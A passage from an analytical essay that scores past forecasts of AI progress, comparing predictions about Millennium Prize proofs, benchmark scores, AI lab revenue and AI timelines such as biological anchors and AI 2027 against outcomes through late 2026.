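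| Todd, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 20% by 2030 |
| Manifold | AI solves one | 31% before 2030 |
| Metaculus and Manifold users, June 2026 | Anthropic solves one | 23% by December 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Anyone solves another one | 10% by the end of 2026 |

In the last two rows, the forecast that anyone will solve a problem should be at least as high as the forecast that Anthropic will, but the superforecasters' figure, from Williams, is less than half the one AI Digest reported for Anthropic alone. Different people made the two forecasts, possibly months apart, and the questions may not match exactly. Still, the 23% forecast for Anthropic was more accurate, even though it was more specific. Over this period, differences between groups of forecasters affected accuracy more than the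 usual advantage of not having to name a company.

The record of past solutions was a poor guide because it contained only one, which came before language models could do any significant mathematics. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which in August 2025 implied about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027. That estimate covers a solution by anyone, and it is close to Todd's 7% for a solution by AI.

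Some forecasters came closer when they split the question up. On Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, and users gave it a 38% chance. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had a forecast of 58% for a solution by anyone. Multiplying the two gives a 22% chance that AI will solve the next problem before 2028, three times Todd's figure, although the forecasts date from different times.

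Traders also seem to have had some idea of which problems would be solved first. On Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025*, they gave Navier–Stokes the highest chance, at 4%, followed by Riemann at 2%. AI solved both in 2026, in that order. The market had only about 20 traders and the probabilities were low, so the correct ranking could easily be luck.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Mathematicians were not obviously better than anyone else at predicting this progress. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Daniel Litt of Toronto bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper fit for a top journal, and had conceded the bet by August 2026.

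### Who gets the credit

Forecasters could still disagree about who solved what. While OpenAI was working on Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result. A forecast that OpenAI would be first was right by a matter of weeks. If Masullo's draft is correct, writing it up a few months sooner would have given a human the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and every forecast that AI would prove it first would have been wrong.

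It is also unclear how much a person may contribute before "AI solved it" stops being true. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work, which began in an easier setting, towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that a key suggestion near the end of the proof came from Claude. That would satisfy a question about substantial assistance, but probably not Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035, two years later than in an earlier version of the forecast from 14 people, so this group's forecast too had become less accurate. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes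 announcement started a similar debate about how much humans and machines each contributed.

### What the trend could have told a forecaster

The ECI was rising quickly, and its straight-line trend was only about five months behind the November 2026 record, so nothing in it suggested a 30-year wait. But to predict a date for Navier–Stokes from the index, a forecaster would also have needed to know how difficult the problem was on the same scale.

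Suppose the formula for benchmarks applies to open problems too, with a slope of 0.1. If a problem has a difficulty of 190, a model with an ECI of 167 has a 9% chance of solving it. If the difficulty is 230, the chance is 0.2%, and models will need almost three more years at the recent pace to reach 9%. Before AI had solved any open problems, the evidence was consistent with both difficulties, because a record of no successes shows only that the problems are hard.

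Todd gives two reasons for his low estimate on the Millennium problems. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. He also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A perfect forecast of FrontierMath would have corrected only the first mistake, because benchmark problems already have known answers.

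The evidence he needed arrived less than four months before Navier–Stokes, in May 2026, when OpenAI's model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), in OpenAI's October release the company's model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or 9%, and had fully solved 63% of the 372.

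When the rate is known, the total is much easier to forecast than any individual result. If each of 4,000 problems has an independent 9.3% chance of producing a result, the total will usually be within about 18 of 372, an error of 5%, but a forecaster could say only that any particular problem had about one chance in eleven. The rate can be hard to know, though. OpenAI had reported 45% in an earlier announcement, and anyone who applied that figure to the new problems would have expected 1,800 results, nearly five times too many.

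The October results also included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts he had considered "complete science fiction". Alpöge announced the full proof six weeks later, when prediction markets still gave it low odds.

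## How the same forecasters did on both kinds of question

If one person forecasts the ECI well and another is badly wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, the first may just be the better forecaster. Four projects allow a fairer comparison because each had the same people forecast both quantities and events in AI: a tournament held in 2022, AI Digest's survey for 2025, an expert panel that began in 2025, and Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026.

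### Benchmarks and events forecast together

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity, from AI to climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four outcomes in AI.

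| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave the lowest probability to the gold medal, the only single event of the four. If we score each probability as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 for the medal and averages 0.77 for the benchmarks. The experts' scores are 0.84 and 0.50. The forecasts of quantities were therefore more accurate, but the medal may just have been the biggest surprise of the four, and none of the benchmarks is a composite.

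The four outcomes are also closer to one test than to four. If they had been independent and the superforecasters' probabilities had been right, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000, or 1 in 500 using the experts' probabilities. It is more likely that most participants misjudged the general pace of AI and so made the same mistake on every question.

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The amount captured is a worldwide total, but forecasting a total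 isn't any easier when a whole industry fails to grow.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate. This made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, although the experts in the two fields were different people. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

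The 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey were more accurate about AI. They forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The table uses figures from Epoch AI. Its last column converts each error into months by extending the pace that respondents expected until it reaches the actual result. The conversion assumes that percentage scores follow an S-curve, RE-Bench scores follow a straight line, and revenue grows exponentially.

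| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Under 1 month, too low |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Under 1 month, too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4–5 months, too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 6 months, too high |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 11 months, too low |
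| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 6 months, too low |

Averaging across benchmarks reduces the forecast error. On the four benchmarks that use percentages, respondents missed by 10 points on average. The mean of their four forecasts was 62.5% and the mean of the four outcomes was 69%, a miss of less than 7 points, because the overestimate on SWE-bench cancelled some of the other errors. Averaging therefore cut the error by about a third, whereas it would have cut it roughly in half if the four misses had been unrelated.

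The overall forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because it combined two opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Respondents needed news of a particular model to get close.

The same people gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy. Their forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, mentioned in the first section, was 30%. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than saying 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that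 category from its framework. Respondents had to judge both what the models could do and how the company would classify it, and some expected OpenAI to play down the risks.

### Revenue as a total

The revenue forecast surprised Epoch AI most. Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole year instead of December's revenue multiplied by twelve, which is higher. But of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly had the right definition and only two clearly had the wrong one. The starting figure was also out of date, because its OpenAI component came from August 2024. A better estimate for the end of 2024 is $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. That is still about five months behind the actual figure of $30.4 billion, a 4.8-fold increase.

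Respondents were overconfident about revenue too. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On average, 81% of these ranges contained the outcome for the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. Revenue is a single outcome, so the 111 ranges people gave for it are not 111 independent tests. Still, respondents were not cautious enough about revenue, even though they knew it was a sum over companies.

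The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has nevertheless grown more steadily than the revenue of either company. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined figure tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026. As a simple backtest, suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster had assumed that each company's revenue, and the combined total, would keep growing at its 2025 rate.

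| Annualized revenue | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Extrapolated to summer 2026 | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.9 billion | $9 billion | $35 billion | $65 billion | 47% too low |
| OpenAI | $5.5 billion | $21 billion | $51 billion | $40 billion | 27% too high |
| Together | $6.4 billion | $30 billion | $83 billion | $105 billion | 21% too low |

Anthropic grew faster than its trend and OpenAI more slowly, so the errors partly cancelled in the total. The gain in accuracy is smaller when measured in months. Anthropic was about three months ahead of its trend, OpenAI was two months behind, and the total was a little under two months ahead.

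By November 2026 the two companies had annualized revenue of about $151 billion. Anthropic reported $81 billion as of 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put OpenAI at about $70 billion. At the growth rate of 2025, they would have reached that total in January 2027, less than two months later. People expected much less:

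- Superforecasters on the expert panel thought the two companies would have $90 billion at the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July, as Todd points out, so the forecast was at least five months too slow.
- Cotra forecast $110 billion for December, including xAI. At the pace she expected, revenue would have reached $151 billion at the end of March 2027, about four months late.
- Even the fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario gave the largest AI company only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

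Todd's own median for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may be slightly too high. At this year's growth rate, revenue would reach that level in about February 2027.

Most people expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, as it normally does. You and Bye note that a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely doubles it in a year. But extrapolation has not always worked either. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and then tripled in 2024, so a forecast of another tenfold rise would have been more than three times too high. Extrapolating the 2024 growth rate would then have given too low a forecast for 2025, while extrapolating the 2025 rate has worked well for 2026.

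You and Bye suggest that revenue growth sped up in 2026 because AI programming agents became good enough for many more uses around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If so, a new ability in a few products sped up growth across the whole industry, much as ChatGPT had in 2023. Anyone forecasting total revenue would have needed to foresee that new ability, or at least allow for one like it.

### An index and ten tasks

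Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include both overall measures and specific achievements. For each of five fields, she named a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed the list in August with help from AI models.

| Field | 80% chance | By August | 20% chance | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
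| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent long one | Not done |
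| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

If the three easier tasks marked "done" or "probably done" are the only successes, her average Brier score is 0.16, which is what a forecaster with accurate probabilities of 80% and 20% should expect. If the other two easier tasks and the paper also count as successes, her score improves to 0.10. Both scores are better than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time, but that baseline is easy to beat, since almost anyone could have guessed that a birthday party would be easier than a wedding.

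Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, a task she expected at the end of December would arrive about three or four months early. She admits that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI too. She also based her figure on a general impression of ten tasks, several still undecided, rather than a measurement.

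Her forecasts of overall measures were at least as far off. Her error on the ECI was about six months, as the first section explained. For METR's time horizon at 50% success, she forecast 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. METR updated its estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, models improving at the pace she expected would have reached that level in late April 2027, so her forecast was at least five months too slow.

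However, the measurement is very uncertain. For example, METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 3.6 doublings above the lower one, which is 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports. An apparent error of five months could therefore partly come from noise.

Cotra also used the index to forecast a single benchmark, the first three tiers of FrontierMath. According to Planned Obsolescence, an ECI of 169 corresponded to a score of about 85%, which she lowered to perhaps 80% because scores tend to rise more slowly near the top. Models reached 94% by September, when the ECI record, as Epoch AI then calculated it, was no higher than 166, so mathematics had improved faster than the overall score implied. Assuming scores follow an S-curve, her forecast of 80% was about 13 months too slow,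 twice her error on the index. Using an S-curve to convert scores into months exaggerates errors near 100%, but even her unadjusted figure of 85% would have been nine months too slow.

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made similar mistakes. Todd, who joined in August 2025, did not expect the FrontierMath record to reach 97% until 2030, and the record passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. Most of the panel, answering between 20 April and 11 May, expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to be about three hours at the end of 2026. According to Todd, models had already reached three hours in April. He had forecast six hours and thinks that is on track.

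One result from the panel also shows how much luck can affect scores on a small benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the four leading models before it had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd gives a higher record of 53% for the end of 2025, so the experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a difference of two or three problems could shift the date a model reaches a given score by years.

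### The errors in months

The table shows the one-year forecasts, plus the panel's forecast of the 80% time horizon, which was made only eight months ahead. All the forecasts were too low except the one for SWE-bench.

| Overall measure | Error in months | Single benchmark | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 (survey) | 6 | RE-Bench in 2025 (survey) | Under 1 |
| ECI in 2026 (Cotra) | 6 | FrontierMath in 2025 (survey) | Under 1 |
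| 50% time horizon in 2026 (Cotra) | At least 5 | OSWorld in 2025 (survey) | 4–5 |
| 80% time horizon in 2026 (panel) | 8 | SWE-bench Verified in 2025 (survey) | 6, too high |
| Revenue in 2026 (Cotra) | 4 | Cybench in 2025 (survey) | 11 |
| Revenue in 2026 (superforecasters) | At least 5 | FrontierMath in 2026 (Cotra) | 13 |

These forecasters missed by about six months on average for both overall measures and single benchmarks, but their errors on overall measures were more consistent. Those errors ranged from four to eight months, all in the same direction, while errors on single benchmarks ranged from six months too high to 13 months too low. Someone who needed to avoid a very large error would have been safer with an overall measure.

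Cotra's forecasts for ten tasks were off by three or four months, which made them as accurate as any of the forecasts of overall measures. These tasks were events, but she didn't have to say which laboratory would succeed, and she chose tasks that already seemed fairly near. Forecasts that AI would solve a Millennium problem were off by far more, as the previous section described. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that events are harder to date than changes in overall measures, even when the same person forecasts both.

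The samples are small, though, and the two columns mostly cover different years. Five of the six overall forecasts were for 2026, when AI improved unusually fast, while five of the six single-benchmark forecasts were for 2025. If all the benchmarks had come from 2026, their errors might have been larger too. Forecasts for the same year are also related, because better models raise the ECI, lengthen time horizons and bring in revenue. Public opinion is also an aggregate, and the survey respondents' forecast of the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem was about nine months ahead of the actual trend.

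### Random error and shared error

The pattern in the table is what we would expect if forecasters shared a tendency to expect too little and also made separate mistakes on each benchmark. Suppose every forecast is b months too slow because of the shared tendency, and each also has its own random error with standard deviation σ. For an average of n forecasts with independent random errors,

typical error = √(b² + σ²/n)

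If b is five months and σ is seven months, a single forecast is typically off by 8.6 months, an average of ten forecasts by 5.5, and an average of a thousand by five.

The formula also applies to averaging forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But the median couldn't correct a belief that nearly everyone held, such as that olympiad gold was a long way off. Forecasts can also be well calibrated across many subjects and still contain such errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

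If the shared error were constant, forecasters could simply add six months of progress to every estimate. But it has changed over time:

- In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, mentions an analysis from 2021 of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was.
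- From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests on benchmark scores, and both experts and superforecasters were far too low on MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved but superforecasters were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).
- Cotra was too high on most benchmarks in AI Digest's survey for 2025, then too low on nearly everything for 2026. Adjusting for her errors in the first year would have made her second-year benchmark forecasts worse.

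Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts underestimated progress. At the beginning of 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of scores as rising in a straight line. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes in late 2025. Choosing a halfway number was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it would have been right if progress had slowed.

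The choice of participants probably explains some of the differences between the studies, but general optimism about AI was not enough to prevent underestimates. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and half of its respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These respondents should have been among the least likely to underestimate AI, but they still expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were also no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected them later.

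Forecasters usually revise their views in small steps. In 2026, the panel again rated how important AI would be by 2040, nine months after first doing so, on a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

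### Extrapolation against judgement

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have been useless for AI benchmarks and would have failed to predict the olympiad medal.

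The institute's more recent tests suggest that judgement helps more with one-off events than with trends. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about data series and on questions from prediction markets, many of which concern one-off events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the data series, while one AI system did so on the market questions. The data-series ranking was preliminary, and the comparison was with AI systems rather than simple formulas, but the superforecasters evidently had less of an advantage when forecasters could work from past data.

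Forecasters who extrapolate AI trends also have to choose which part of the past to extend. In March 2026, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra calculated what different choices would have implied for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year, starting from five hours at the beginning of January.

| Period used | Doubling time | Forecast for December 2026 |
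|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had started with the forecast from the rule of thumb and raised it to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. The horizon was about 40 hours in November and doubling every 3.6 months, so it should be a little over 50 hours by the end of December. The shortest period therefore gave the best forecast. She concluded that extrapolating from the previous year alone would have been more accurate.

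That would also have worked for revenue in 2026, but not in 2024, when growth slowed sharply after the first year of ChatGPT. Using a short period makes a lasting change visible sooner, but it also makes a temporary surge look permanent. At the start of 2026, a forecaster choosing between 16 and 54 hours had to judge whether the speed-up of 2025 would last, and the data on time horizons were not enough to tell.

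## What this means for AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, such as being able to replace software engineers. Most timelines combine an aggregate trend with a judgement about where on that trend the milestone lies. If METR's time horizon is now H hours, the milestone needs a horizon of T hours, and the horizon doubles every d months, then

months to go = d × log₂(T / H)

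Suppose the horizon is 16 hours. One forecaster thinks AI can replace engineers once it can do tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). Another thinks it will have to do tasks that take a year (2,000 hours). The horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach the first threshold and 7 times to reach the second.

| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
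| One month of work | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year of work | 28 months | 49 months |

The choice of target matters at least as much as the slope. The two forecasters could agree on every past and future measurement and still give dates one or two years apart. A backtest can help to choose between slopes but not between targets, because no AI has yet reached the milestone.

The starting level matters less than the growth rate. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that policymakers should watch the slope and not worry about whether the time horizon is 12 or 16 hours. At four months per doubling, that difference shifts a forecast by less than two months. The forecast date also depends on which horizon is chosen as the target, and better measurements would not settle that choice. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach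 a month of work in about June 2027 and a year of work in about July 2028.

The trend may also not be exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a month of work after 12 months and a year of work after 21. It passes every finite target within 40 months, because 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. The exact target therefore matters less to a forecaster who expects this kind of growth.

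### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors gave the best-known AI timeline of the early 2020s. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could match people, and then when somebody could afford it. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Nobody knew how much it would take to match people, so she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain. The highest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution.

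Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that was about twenty years too late, mostly because she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. The post relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her assumptions with later data. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, while Crox estimates that they became three times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

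According to the blog, effective compute would have to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude to reach the target. The table shows how long that would take at different constant growth rates.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 22 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms improving 68% a year | 4.7× | 18 |
| Cotra's, with algorithms improving threefold | 8.3× | 13 |
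| All of Crox's corrections | 10.7× | 12 |

The 68% in the second row comes from the study Cotra mainly relied on. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, had halved every 16 months. She lowered the figure because researchers could work directly on image recognition but not on an AI that did not exist yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

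The corrected rate is uncertain too. Anson Ho's range for algorithmic progress, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, would put the wait between 5 and 14 years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, later criticized Cotra's model, in remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten, for treating such quantities as single values. That made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect.

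Her strange collection of targets did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and removing all but the most plausible one hardly changes the result. This is partly because the milestone was twelve orders of magnitude away, which is 40 doublings, so making the target 12 times as high adds only 9% to the wait. In the example with time horizons, a target 12 times as high doubles the wait, because the lower target is only 3.4 doublings away. An error in the slope changes the wait by the same proportion at any distance. As AI approaches a milestone, forecasters should therefore expect to argue more about what the milestone requires and less about the trend.

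### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* depicts AI that can fully automate programming early in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. When it was published, this timeline was faster than any of its authors' median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028, and that his co-authors expected later dates. The post suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

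In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The individual results varied a lot:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, up from 72%, when the scenario had 85%.
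- METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model. But the curve they had published contained an error, and compared with that curve the pace was 0.66.

The overall grade would have been 75% instead of 65% if they had counted every prediction equally, although they thought that was a worse measure. They revised the grade to about 75% in July as more data came in, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

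The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before its end. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods become 32 and 51 months, so the events of 2027 would take place between December 2027 and July 2029. At 75%, they would take place between August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than the February grade implied, because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow.

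This conversion assumes that everything in the scenario moves at the same speed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. This was the quantity that differed most from the scenario, and it is arguably the most important one for the ending. A company's valuation can be months late without affecting the rest of the story, but the rapid climb to superintelligence in 2027 depends on AI speeding up research.

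### From April to August 2026

The AI Futures Project, which employs both men, revised its timelines several times in 2026. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The table gives the authors' median dates.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
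| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the first revision. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. No new measurement required this second change, which he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

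By August the authors had become dissatisfied with the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the target. One uses revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder meant an uplift of 20. Small changes to these inputs move the date by years:

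- With Kokotajlo's numbers, log₂(19/1) is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.
- An Anthropic staff survey in April found an uplift of 4. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, there are 2.7 doublings left, and the date is May 2027.
- A METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04, though METR thought its results were biased downwards. With that figure and a doubling time of five months, there are 8.9 doublings left, and the date is April 2030.

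The target is less uncertain here than with time horizons, but the starting level is far more so.

The three methods nevertheless gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the methods differ only in how they set the amount of effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They share the rest of the model, so if it is wrong about how quickly effective compute will grow, all three dates will be wrong. The authors' own forecasts still differed widely. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

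### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The next revision followed METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

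The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models it has not released. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

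METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

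The AI Futures Project treated the estimate as a major surprise. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the AI-driven speed-up at 1.7 times. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The estimated speed-up was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although three months earlier the group had judged the year's progress to be slower than in the scenario.

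Kokotajlo and the other forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who was the most bullish, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

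Their methods gave a range of dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
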